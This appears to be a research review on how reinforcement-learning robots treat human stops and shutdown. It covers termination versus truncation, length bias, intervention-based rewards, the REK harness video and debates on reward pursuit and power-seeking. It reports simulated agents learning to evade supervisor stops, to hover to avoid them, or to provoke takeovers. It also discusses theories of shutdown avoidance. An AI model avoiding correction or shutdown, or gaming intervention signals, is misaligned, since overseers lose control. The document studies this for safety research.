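| CQL | 851 | 504 | 595 | 447 | 962 |

Researchers have proved that the value estimates are pessimistic for only two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI. Results for IQL and CQL, which are popular in practice, were less consistent. Behavioural cloning lasted 541 steps.

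The negated reward is the hardest case to explain. The true reward is 1 per step for being upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Negating it penalizes the Hopper for standing and penalizes it more for hopping forward, so by the sign rule the best policy is to fall at once. ATAC's policies stayed up anyway, even when the recordings came from a Hopper acting at random. That Hopper lasted 22 steps on average, while ATAC's policies trained on its recordings with negated rewards lasted 959 steps.

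### Pessimism and recordings that stop short

Pessimism about outcomes missing from the data is half of the explanation. Because the falls were deleted, the recordings don't show what happens after the Hopper tips too far. The algorithm therefore gives low values to actions that lead there, and bootstrapping passes those values back to earlier states. They can be low enough to outweigh a penalty on every step. If the worst reward in the data is −1 and γ is 0.99, staying up forever gives a discounted return of at least −100, but ATAC's settings allow value estimates as low as −200 for actions that leave the data.

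Behavioural cloning has no such mechanism, because it copies the recorded actions one at a time, including those that led to a fall a second later.

The other half is in the data. A Hopper that moves badly soon falls, which ends the recording, so longer recordings tend to be better. In the dataset above, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. Li and colleagues call this pattern length bias. Because of it, a policy that stays within the data for a long time has to behave like the Hopper in the good recordings.

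The effect disappears without length bias. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so every recording is 1,000 steps long, and policies trained there on wrong rewards in most cases did no better than the recorded behaviour or behavioural cloning. Varied data also weakens the effect. Hopper and Walker2D recordings that mix many policies contain several ways to stay within the data, and only the true reward separates the good ones from the bad. Policies trained on such data with wrong rewards generally scored worse than those trained with the true reward, although ATAC's policies still kept the Hopper up for more than 900 steps.

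The true reward also had some influence on the results with wrong rewards. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tested trained policies on the real task to choose among up to four settings, which affect how pessimistic an algorithm is. An engineer with only the wrong reward could not do that.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the effect as a reason to reject a dataset when testing algorithms that learn a reward from people's preferences. It first trains policies on each dataset with the same three wrong rewards. If those policies are good anyway, the dataset can't be used to tell whether a learned reward is any good.

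*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) found a similar tolerance for bad rewards in a simulated insulin controller. Its designers reversed the sign of a growing share of the reward labels, and the controller still performed well with 80% of them reversed. They suggest pessimism as a cause, but their method also keeps the policy close to one already trained for safety, which could produce the same result without pessimism.

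Research on scheduling jobs across machines supports the point about varied data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that recordings of random schedules can train a better policy than recordings of good ones, because the random schedules show the outcomes of more actions. The advantage shrank or reversed when the recordings were incomplete or the reward did not track the real objective. Neither this paper nor the insulin study repeats the walking experiments.

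### Survival as staying within the data

Li and colleagues use "survival" in a technical sense, to mean staying within the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of finding the highest-return policy, under whatever rewards it has, among policies that never take an action the data doesn't cover. The Hopper stayed upright because the researchers had deleted the falls, so every state in the data was upright. They deleted the falls because a recorded fall adds an absorbing state to the data, and a policy could then stay within the data by falling.

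Their experiments with a simulated robot arm show how this differs from an incentive to keep operating. They used 15 tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, with 110 recordings of each. An attempt terminated when it succeeded and otherwise ran to a limit of 500 steps. The random and negated rewards were never below zero, so the long failures had higher recorded returns than the short successes. An ordinary learner would get the most reward by not finishing the task, like the arm that holds its part for ever to collect an alive bonus.

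ATAC and PSPI nevertheless produced policies that generally succeeded about as often as behavioural cloning, or more often. Success leads to an absorbing state that counts as part of the data forever, while a failed recording stops at the time limit, with no data after it. Here the "survival instinct" made the arm finish the task and end the episode.

An engineer can use this to enforce safety limits by leaving unsafe steps out of the data. Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, deleted every step that broke a safety rule, and ran ATAC on the rest without changing the algorithm. The policies met the cost limit on nine datasets, one of them exactly at the limit. The best specialised method for each dataset met it on seven. In four tasks that involve moving in a circle, however, the costs of ATAC's policies were 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

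Whether an offline learner avoids being stopped depends on how the recordings it learns from represent a stop. Li and colleagues list human intervention as a common source of length bias, since people who collect data on real robots often step in before something breaks. If the recording ends there, a pessimistic algorithm gives low values to the states that led up to the intervention, even though nobody penalized the intervention.

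## When the episode ends because a person stops the robot

Some teams deliberately penalise human intervention, and others build their training around it. The supervisor may press an emergency stop, which ends the attempt, or temporarily take over the controls. Engineers who test self-driving vehicles call such an intervention a disengagement, because it switches off the autonomous mode. The robot can learn to avoid stops, disregard them or provoke them, depending on the reward for the stop and on whether the software records a termination or a truncation.

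### Early experiments on a road and on sidewalks

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric car to keep its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. The policy received one camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and output a steering command and a target speed. The reward was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver touched the controls or pressed the emergency stop. The driver then put the car back in its lane for the next attempt.

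A takeover carried no penalty, but the software recorded it as a termination, so the car lost the reward it would have earned by driving on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that would otherwise have held a steady speed lost the equivalent of nine more steps of reward. The best version learned to drive the whole stretch without a takeover after 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 takeovers over the same distance.

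Some stops had nothing to do with how the car drove, such as when other drivers wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then choose an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the model to its state before the episode began, so the stop did not affect training.

Kendall and colleagues also saw a weakness in their reward. A car can travel further between takeovers by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, which cross oncoming traffic. Their lane-following task had no such turns, so the experiment could not show whether the car would learn to avoid them.

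In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) applied the idea to a small wheeled robot on sidewalks. A person followed it with a remote control and disengaged it when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway. The team collected 17.4 km of driving with 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. They trained a network to predict the probability of disengagement at each coming step from a camera image and a series of planned steering commands. The robot then followed the plan with the lowest total probability across its steps.

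The recordings could not show what the robot would have done after a disengagement, so the team filled the missing steps with further disengagements. In a ten-step plan, a disengagement at step 3 therefore adds 8 to the total, while one at step 10 adds 1. The planner delays disengagements as long as it can, as it would with a bonus for every step without one.

On 2.3 km of unfamiliar sidewalk, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for a policy that copied the recorded driving. The team's reproduction of the 2018 driving method averaged 2 metres, but its reward differed from the original's because it gave −1 for a disengagement and nothing for speed. Retraining the network on data from another 1.3 km of sidewalk raised the robot's average distance on that stretch from 101 to 218 metres.

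Kahn and colleagues argue that a robot will perform the task if it learns to avoid disengagements, so nobody has to write a reward for the task. Their robot suited this argument unusually well because the planner chose only the heading, so the robot could not avoid disengagements by standing still.

### The intervention as the whole reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes the task reward. The robot receives −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The supervisor may steer for a few steps before handing back control, and the episode continues.

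The method relies on the fact that people can often recognise a mistake they can't correct well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The timing of the intervention is evidence that the car had already been driving badly. Bootstrapping passes the −1 back to the earlier actions, so the car can learn not to get that close, whereas a car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment.

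To test this, the team used simulated supervisors of varying skill. A supervisor usually stepped in when its own action was better than the policy's by some margin, according to a separate value estimate. One Hopper supervisor scored about 15% of the reference score when it controlled the Hopper itself. The policy trained on its interventions reached 108%, while two methods that copied its corrections reached 25% and 20%. In a task where a simulated hand rotates a pen, the average score fell from 78 to 35 when the interventions came at random times.

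The method also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. Within six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in every trial. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds.

For their proofs, Luo and colleagues add 1 to every reward. The robot then earns 1 for each step without an intervention, in effect an alive bonus, and 0 for a step that leads to one. They note that the added constant does not change the result. This is correct as long as the task continues after an intervention, because at γ = 0.99 the constant adds 100 to every policy's discounted return. If an intervention ended the episode, a robot that could otherwise avoid interventions forever would lose 1 point by being stopped under the original reward and 100 under the shifted one.

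### The hidden cost of a termination

Pronovost and colleagues study emergency stops after which nobody takes over. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, such as one trained to copy demonstrations. It then adjusts this policy using a reward of −1 for each stop and a separate reward for acting as the prior policy would. RIFT records each stop as a truncation.

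The researchers also recorded the stops as terminations in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a small craft fires its engines to land on a pad. They set the added reward to zero, so a stop carried no penalty. Further training should then have left the policy close to the prior one, but the lander learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues conclude that early termination by itself is enough to make a policy avoid interventions regardless of the consequences.

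The critic's target shows where the pressure comes from. Here is the target for a stop with the usual reward of −1, at γ = 0.99:

| Estimated value of the next state | Target after a termination | Target after a truncation | Effect of choosing termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −1 | 28.7 | The stop costs 29.7 more |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | None |
| −30 | −1 | −30.7 | The stop costs 29.7 less |

In the first row, the engineer has set a penalty of 1, but the robot also loses 29.7 in expected future reward when the episode ends. Nobody chose that second number, and it grows as the robot gets better at its task.

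Setting the added reward to zero removes the −1 from the target but leaves the 29.7. A stop could still deprive the lander of reward in that experiment, because the method also rewards it for resembling the prior policy and for keeping some randomness in its actions. The critic presumably gave continuing a positive value, since the lander learned to avoid stops.

This is one experiment on one simulated task, but the collapse is unlikely to be a general fault of the fine-tuning, because the team chose training settings that kept performance stable when the added reward was zero. With truncation, a stop that carries no penalty does not itself lower the critic's estimate. This resembles the aim of research on safe interruptibility, which seeks learners whose behaviour is not biased by interruptions.

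In the last row of the table, the robot loses reward while it works. Like the walking robot with only an energy penalty, it gets the most reward by ending the episode early. If it loses 1 point per step and needs about 36 more steps to finish, it loses 1 point by provoking the person to stop it and about 30 by finishing the job.

A current method for humanoids penalizes each step and adds a large penalty for needing help. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, trains a humanoid to put bread in a toaster and wipe a whiteboard. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1 point. If the robot is about to fail, an operator in a motion-capture suit takes over and completes the task, and the attempt receives a penalty of 500. Without discounting, an attempt that the operator finishes 200 steps after taking over totals about −700 points from the moment of takeover, compared with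 about −200 if the robot finishes alone in the same time.

The researchers apply the penalty a little after the takeover, once the operator starts to make steady progress, because even skilled operators hesitate or pull the robot's hands back while they adjust to its pose. The low values then cover this awkward phase as well as the robot's own mistakes, but not the recovery that follows. Over three rounds of data collection and training, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. A method that only copied the operators' interventions did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

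### Two ways to avoid a stop

A robot can avoid stops by behaving acceptably or by staying out of situations where the supervisor steps in. A penalty for each stop rewards both equally.

Pronovost and colleagues produced the second kind of avoidance in Lunar Lander. Their simulated supervisor stopped the lander only if it came down too fast near the ground. They trained one group of landers with RIFT and another with their version of RLIF, which used the same stops but left out RIFT's reward for resembling the prior policy. Both groups learned to avoid stops, the RIFT landers by landing gently and the RLIF landers by staying away from the ground.

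Staying in the air made sense under the RLIF reward, because a gentle landing and an endless hover both score 0. If a landing attempt has even a 2% chance of being stopped, landing scores −0.02 on average, so hovering is better. RLIF's algorithm also rewards randomness in the actions, which probably favours open air, where the craft can fire its engines almost at random without being stopped.

RIFT breaks the tie by penalizing the lander for departing from the prior policy. In the team's implementation, the penalty on each step is 0.2 times the squared difference between the lander's engine commands, which range from −1 to 1, and those of the prior policy. A difference of 0.5 in one command gives a penalty of 0.05, so 20 such steps are penalized as much as one emergency stop. The lander can slow its final descent without incurring too large a penalty, but it would have to depart from the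 prior policy for much longer to stay in the air.

The researchers explain the problem geometrically, representing each policy as a point that records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The points for all possible policies form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest stops form one of its faces. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face is a single point, and avoiding stops is the same as doing the task. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, the face is large and contains many useless policies.

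They prove that when the face contains more than one policy, any fixed rule for choosing among them will lead to a bad choice for some task, so information about the task has to come from somewhere else. To check this, they gave RIFT a prior policy that was trained only to avoid stops and landed successfully almost half the time. RIFT barely changed that policy's success rate.

In other tests, the simulated supervisor stopped the lander whenever its action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The researchers then made the supervisor slow or unreliable. The table shows how often the trained landers succeeded:

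| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Overlooks 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Wrongly stops about 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

The results for late reactions matter for real supervision because people take time to respond. If the stop comes 32 steps after the mistake, the penalty applies to whatever the lander is doing by then.

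The comparison tests RLIF under harder conditions than its original experiments did. Luo and colleagues also trained on what the supervisor did after taking over, but an emergency stop provides no corrective actions. The supervisor in Pronovost and colleagues' tests was a policy trained on the true reward, and no people took part. They list this as a limitation and explain that they could not have controlled human supervisors so precisely.

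In one experiment, the researchers made the supervisor stricter than the expert by changing the rule on descent speed to prohibit some of what the expert policy did. Acceptable behavior by the RIFT landers then included coming down more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back for a second attempt if the first failed.

People may also step in for different reasons than simulated supervisors do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. Compared with the best available actions, the robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they did not, but people tended to intervene after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed.

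It is harder for a robot to avoid being stopped by doing nothing if its supervisor reacts to stalled progress. A lander that hovered for long enough would eventually draw an intervention. But the people in this study were helping a robot finish a task. A safety driver has less reason to take over from a car that keeps to easy roads, and someone guarding an emergency stop may have no reason to press it when a robot stands idle.

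### Predicting when the person will step in

A learning algorithm can also build an explicit model of the supervisor. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, propose one called the Termination Markov Decision Process, or Termination MDP. It represents a supervisor whose annoyance builds up. Each action adds a hidden cost to a running tally, and on every step the chance of a stop is

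chance of a stop = 1/(1 + e^(b − tally))

where b measures the supervisor's patience. With b = 4, the chance is 1.8% per step at a tally of 0, 12% at a tally of 2 and 50% at a tally of 4. If the tally then stayed the same, the stop would come after about 56, 8 or 2 steps on average. A stop counts as a termination.

The algorithm never observes the hidden costs, so it estimates them by comparing steps on which the supervisor stopped the robot with steps on which the supervisor did nothing. The policy receives the estimated tally as an extra input. The algorithm also uses the estimated chance of not being stopped as the discount factor. With the numbers above, it multiplies future reward by 0.98 at each step when the supervisor is calm and by 0.5 when the tally reaches 4. The constraint methods for walking robots discount future reward in a similar way, but they base the discount on the size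 of a torque or speed violation rather than on a prediction of whether a person will stop the robot.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method in a driving game that rewards the car for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger secretly disliked the car collecting coins, and each coin made the passenger more likely to end the ride. An ordinary learner scored 5.3. Adding a fixed penalty for being stopped raised the score to 5.9, and modelling the passenger raised it to 8.7.

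For another version, five people watched driving sequences and ended them when they felt "continual discomfort". The team trained a network on the resulting 512 terminations and used it to simulate the passenger. The ordinary learner scored 4.9, the learner with a fixed penalty scored 7.4, and the learner that modeled the passenger scored 8.3. A variant that also penalized the car for the estimated tally at every step scored 11.8.

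Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination does not conflict with maximising reward, because a car that drives for longer can collect more reward. This holds in their game, where the car can only prolong the ride by doing less of what the passenger dislikes. With real passengers, the algorithm would learn which actions tend to precede a stop, and these may differ from the actions passengers would object to if they noticed them. It would estimate a low cost for bad driving that passengers don't notice.

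The best policy in this model also depends on the passenger's current mood. The car can run over a coin to overtake when the tally is low, but it has to be more careful when the tally is high. In the driving game, the passenger forgot anything more than 30 decisions old, so the car could collect more coins by spreading them out over time. This policy has an input that tracks how close a person is to stopping the car, whereas the simulated Ant's readings contain nothing about people.

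### Learning from stops without chasing or fleeing them

There are good reasons to use stops in training. For some tasks, such as unfolding a cloth, it is very hard to write a program that measures success, but a person can easily see when the robot is going wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that companies already collect disengagement data when they test their vehicles. A robot whose training ignored stops could keep making the mistakes that led people to stop it.

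None of these reasons requires treating the stop as a termination. An engineer can record it as a truncation, choose an explicit penalty and discard stops that had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour, as Kendall and colleagues did. But truncation removes only the hidden penalty, so the explicit one still gives the robot a reason to avoid stops. In RLIF's reward, only the explicit penalty distinguished landing from staying in the air.

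Rewarding interventions creates the opposite problem. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for each step on which a person is in control, to encourage it to explore what the person did. With an ordinary critic, bootstrapping would pass the bonus back to the actions that triggered the intervention. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an action that led to a 20-step takeover would gain about 18 points, so the robot would learn to provoke takeovers.

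They prevent this by training two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the first critic:

target = task reward + bonus + γ × (first critic's estimate for the next state)

The method gives the bonus to the human's own actions but not to the mistake that led to them. Its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

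*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a scheduler to decide whether a robot arm should follow its own policy, return to a demonstrated path or run a scripted routine. Using either of the last two slightly reduces the scheduler's reward. A person can override any of the three at any time, but the scheduler cannot choose to call for a person, and its reward has no separate term for a takeover. The arm's own policy still learns from the person's corrections.

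In tests on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the system succeeded 90% of the time with a human intervention rate of 0.8%. A widely used method in which an operator makes all the corrections succeeded 84% of the time with an intervention rate of 54%.

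## Whether the trained robot has acquired a disposition to keep going

A lander that learns to descend slowly because fast descents lead to stops has acquired a habit for one situation. A robot with a disposition to keep going would also try to prolong its operation in new situations. Both descriptions can fit the same training data, so it matters which one is claimed and what evidence would support it.

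The most modest claim is that the policy avoids particular states that came before endings in training. An experimenter can test this by training two policies that differ only in how the software records the ending and counting how often each one enters those states. The Lunar Lander experiment came close to this test, and its landers learned to avoid stops when the software recorded them as terminations.

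A separate claim is that the critic predicts low value in those states. Anyone who has kept the critic can test the claim by running it on recorded states and comparing its estimates with the rewards that followed. A low estimate explains how training pushed the policy away from a state, but it doesn't show that the policy can recognise the danger, because critics often receive information that the policy lacks, such as the signal Chen and colleagues gave their critic to mark which robots were exempt from the contact rules.

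The claim that the robot has a general tendency to prolong its operation needs evidence from outside training. The robot would have to face an unfamiliar kind of ending, do something that delays it, and give up some other reward to do so. The evidence would be stronger if the robot delayed endings in different ways in different settings, because a single movement, such as a quick step to the side, usually has a simpler explanation. The "survival instinct" described in offline reinforcement learning does not meet this standard, because it consists of staying close to the recorded data.

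### Inside the Solo-12 controller

A walking policy is small enough for its designers to list everything that goes in and comes out. The one that Chane-Sane and colleagues ran on Solo-12 receives these numbers at each step:

- the positions and velocities of the 12 joints
- the 12 numbers of its own previous action
- three commands, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning
- 143 terrain heights, on a grid of 13 by 11 points spaced 8 cm apart

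The researchers' settings for simulated sensor noise include two more sets of three numbers, presumably the body's rotation and tilt. That makes 188 inputs. They pass through three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, with roughly 260,000 adjustable weights in all, and come out as 12 numbers, one per joint. Each output shifts a joint's target angle away from a default pose. A simpler controller then sets the torque, in newton metres, 10,000 times a second:

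torque = 4 × (target angle − measured angle) − 0.2 × joint velocity

A Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, runs the policy 50 times a second. It doesn't run the critic, a network of the same size, or compute any reward. The critic's estimates about a bad landing or an overloaded knee now affect the robot only through the changes they caused in the policy's weights during training.

None of the inputs indicates the position of a power switch, the charge in the battery or the presence of a person. In the real tests, the software looked up the terrain heights on a stored map of the obstacle course, using motion-capture cameras to find the robot's position, so a person who stepped in front of Solo-12 would not have changed any of the 143 inputs. The policy also has almost no memory, because the only past information it receives is an action from a fiftieth of a second earlier.

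The policy always computes the same output from the same input. If a hand on the switch changes no input, the hand cannot change the robot's movements, so Solo-12 cannot act to avoid being switched off this way, whatever its training rewarded.

An operator can direct the robot through velocity commands. One of the style limits requires the robot to return to its default pose when the commanded velocity is zero. On flat ground, Solo-12 learned to stop walking on command because breaking this limit risked losing future reward.

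A person can also affect the readings by touching the robot. If somebody picks up Solo-12 to reach its switch, its legs no longer carry any weight, so the joints move differently. The policy will respond to the changed readings, and its response may look like resistance.

### Why a suspended robot may thrash

Engineers often hang a humanoid from a rope or frame while they test it. *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests with a suspended Unitree G1, a baseline controller responded to the rope's normal swinging as if the robot were losing its balance, and its emergency corrections caused violent oscillations. A swaying body and unloaded feet are signs of a fall when a robot is on the ground, and a fast step or arm swing may prevent it. On a rope, the same correction can add to the swing, which then triggers a larger correction.

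The researchers addressed this by including the rope in training. They modelled its pull as a spring with a damper, increased the force gradually and varied where on the body it acted. In simulated suspension, their measure of how abruptly the robot's actions changed was 0.38 for the full method and 4.52 for a version trained without the added forces. Two baseline controllers scored 2.49 and 5.66. On the real robot, only the full method completed a test in which the G1 was lifted, worked in the air and landed on its feet.

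The policy in these tests had no input for the rope's force. The critic received that force and the body's true velocity during training, so it could more easily distinguish a harmless swing from a fall. The policy had to learn the difference from the body's rotation and tilt, its joints and its previous actions.

This explanation also fits a video that spread in July 2025, in which a humanoid belonging to the robot-combat company REK thrashed in its harness and pulled down the crane that held it. Many viewers thought it was trying to break free. Futurism reported that Cix Liv of REK blamed human error, saying the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) also called an escape attempt unlikely. But the explanation relies on Liv's account, and Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid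 robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the clip. The two news reports also differ on whether the robot was a Unitree G1 or the larger H1.

A similar video of an H1 in a Chinese factory that May is less informative. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, the engineers switched the robot off before it hurt anyone. New Atlas could only suggest that the tether might have upset its balance.

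The G1 experiments still show a practical danger. Someone who wants to shut down a humanoid may have to hold or lift it first, and a balance controller trained without such forces could injure that person. Training with external forces addresses this danger directly, while changing how the software records episode endings might not help at all.

### Cameras, memory and language

A policy can sometimes infer information that no labelled input provides. Boston Dynamics' *Training a humanoid robot for hard work* explains that the policy trained to carry a refrigerator on the company's current Atlas adapts to the load's mass, position and grip through body sensing alone. Such a policy could probably also learn to detect from its joints that a person was holding the robot, especially if it had a memory of recent readings. It would learn this only if training included people, or forces like theirs,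 and the right response earned more reward.

Cameras can show a hand before it touches anything, but on many current humanoids, the network that receives the camera images is separate from the one that learned to stay upright. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes a robot with two learned parts. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, receives the camera images. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps the robot steady while it carries heavy boxes. For one task, the team recorded more than 150 episodes in which a person wearing a headset operated the robot's upper body.

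In this arrangement, images of someone approaching the switch would go to the model that learns from human demonstrations, and that training includes no alive bonus. The controller, which may have learned from falls and survival rewards, typically works from readings of the robot's own body. A disposition to avoid shutdown would have to come from the demonstrations, the model's earlier training or some interaction between the model and the controller.

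Some robots do combine vision with reward training. The SoloParkour version of Solo-12 had a depth camera and a survival bonus, but it trained only on obstacle courses, so it could not have learned there that an approaching person might end an episode. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 also has cameras, but its reward favours finishing a task quickly.

A robot with cameras and memory could learn to avoid being stopped if engineers trained it on a positive reward, let people stop it in view of the cameras, and recorded those stops as terminations. It could then connect the sight of a hand with the loss of later reward. A model trained on human writing could also learn avoidance in another way, because it may already represent what being switched off means.

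### The dispute over reward and goals

A robot might also avoid shutdown without any such experience if training had taught it to pursue reward for its own sake. It would then have a reason to avoid anything that stopped the reward, including events it had never encountered. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues against the idea that training teaches this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument concerns methods such as PPO, the usual choice for training walking robots.

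Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Suppose a person trains a robot to collect rubbish by pressing a reward button each time it puts something in the bin. A reward optimizer would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner thinks training is unlikely to produce such a robot, because each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Here, those are the computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. No computation concerning the button has contributed to a reward, so none is strengthened.

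One objection is that training selects policies that collect a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that aim for reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies the reward. If the goal is always the only red object in view, a policy that heads for red objects scores as well as one that heads for reward. In a walking simulation, a level torso, feet under the body, long episodes and a high total of alive bonuses nearly always occur together. A high score therefore doesn't show which of these the policy would maintain if they stopped occurring together.

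Others expect reward to play a larger part. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply to Turner's essay, attributes to the writer gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The case is clearest for planning algorithms, which predict the reward of several possible actions and choose the action with the highest. A network trained by PPO could also develop its own planning process, in which case the simplicity of the training algorithm would be weak evidence that the network does not pursue reward. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, see reward maximisation as a source of misaligned goals and list reward tampering as a possible result.

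The theorems about ideal agents and failure penalties give this side some support, since they describe the policy with the highest return. The better a learning algorithm works, and the more situations it covers, the closer the trained policy comes to that ideal policy. Turner answers that the guarantees of reaching an optimal policy depend on exploration that no real system could carry out, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

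Both sides can accept that a robot will learn to avoid a type of termination that happens often in training and that it can influence. They disagree about whether it will avoid a power-off, if it has never experienced one. To avoid a power-off for the sake of reward, the robot would have to predict that it was coming, represent the reward it would lose and choose its actions accordingly. Solo-12's policy receives no information that would let it predict a power-off, and it has almost no memory, which leaves it little means of carrying out a plan. The dispute therefore matters much more for robots with cameras and a planner than for the walking controllers that receive most of the alive bonuses.

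### Goals that match only in training

A system can pursue the wrong goal in a new situation even if it doesn't pursue reward. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. The coin was at the end of the level in training, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level.

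*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can produce this error when the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. Suppose the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end then loses only 0.1% of the available reward, so training on the average does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. The agent's shortfall in the unusual levels is 100%, so the largest regret stays high until the agent learns to reach the coin there. The paper proves that a policy that comes close to this objective is robust to the error.

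For a walking robot, the intended goal is to stay on its feet, and a possible wrong one is to keep operating. The difference matters when somebody switches off a robot that is standing safely. Time limits are partly comparable to shutdown because they end many episodes while the robot is still upright. When the software records them as truncations, they create no incentive for the robot to outlast the episode. If the software recorded them as terminations and the robot could postpone them, training would reward both staying upright and lasting longer.

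Some researchers expect trained agents to avoid shutdown more often than not in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, model a trained agent as maximising a learned reward function, which could be any function that produces the right behaviour in training. The agent then reaches a new state where it can either shut down or move to other states that it can keep revisiting.

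If shutting down is best under a learned reward function, swapping the rewards for the shutdown state and a state the agent can revisit makes moving on better, provided the agent discounts later rewards only slightly. With nine such revisitable states, every function that makes shutdown best has nine counterparts that don't. If all the functions are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

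In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He compares it to supposing that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has no guidance about whether to steal an unattended albino snake. Trained systems respond to features that familiar and unfamiliar situations share, so their behaviour in training constrains what they do elsewhere. He accepts the separate concern that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. That concern applies to walking simulations, where the robot usually receives none.

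An experiment with small networks gives Thorstad's objection some support. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Each maze had one goal, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point and ended the episode, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage, usually with a different goal. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

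Training had not determined what the agents should do with these pairs, but their choices were consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often reach the object with the higher score. The predictions were right for 89.7% of the held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. If every reward function that fitted the training had been equally likely, there would have been no reason to expect the agents to favour objects that resembled their old goals.

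The same results are a reason not to assume that a simple network can't acquire a general preference. The agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after 3 million steps of training on a different one. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. By analogy, a robot might keep avoiding human stops if its early training recorded them as terminations, even if later training recorded them as truncations. Nobody has shown this for robots, but the MIT Humanoid similarly kept its legs turned inward after that was no longer useful.

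### An experiment with a warning light

A direct test would be to train two groups of identical simulated walkers with one extra input, a warning light. While the light is on, the simulator has a 2% chance of cutting the power at each time step, however well the robot walks. The robot can step on a pad that turns the light off for 100 time steps, but the detour lowers its reward by 5 points. The only difference between the groups is that the software records a power cut as a termination for one and as a truncation for the other.

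Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, never falls and has a discount factor of 0.99. If power cuts count as terminations, the value of ignoring the light is

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.98 × V, so V ≈ 33.6

Using the pad once gives 100 safe steps, worth 63.4, and then a return to the warning:

63.4 + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 33.6 − 5 ≈ 70.7

If power cuts count as truncations, ignoring the light is worth 100 and using the pad is worth 95. Robots trained with terminations should therefore learn to delay the power cut, while robots trained with truncations should ignore the light and keep walking.

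The light should stay steady rather than count down. With a visible countdown, every truncation would come at "zero seconds left". No robot ever continues from that state, so the critic would get no training on it. If the critic's value estimate for that state stayed near zero, the truncation would work like a termination. With a steady light, the last state looks like many others from which the robot did continue.

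A difference between the groups would show that the robots had learned from the record of the ending to delay this particular power cut. To test for a general tendency, the experimenter would stop training, replace the warning light with a buzzer or an approaching hand, and change how the robot could delay the power cut. Both groups would first need to learn what the new signals meant, in a task where nothing cut the power. If a robot then gave up reward to delay several unfamiliar kinds of power-off, that would be evidence of a disposition to keep going, whereas using the pad only when it saw the old light would show a learned response to the light.

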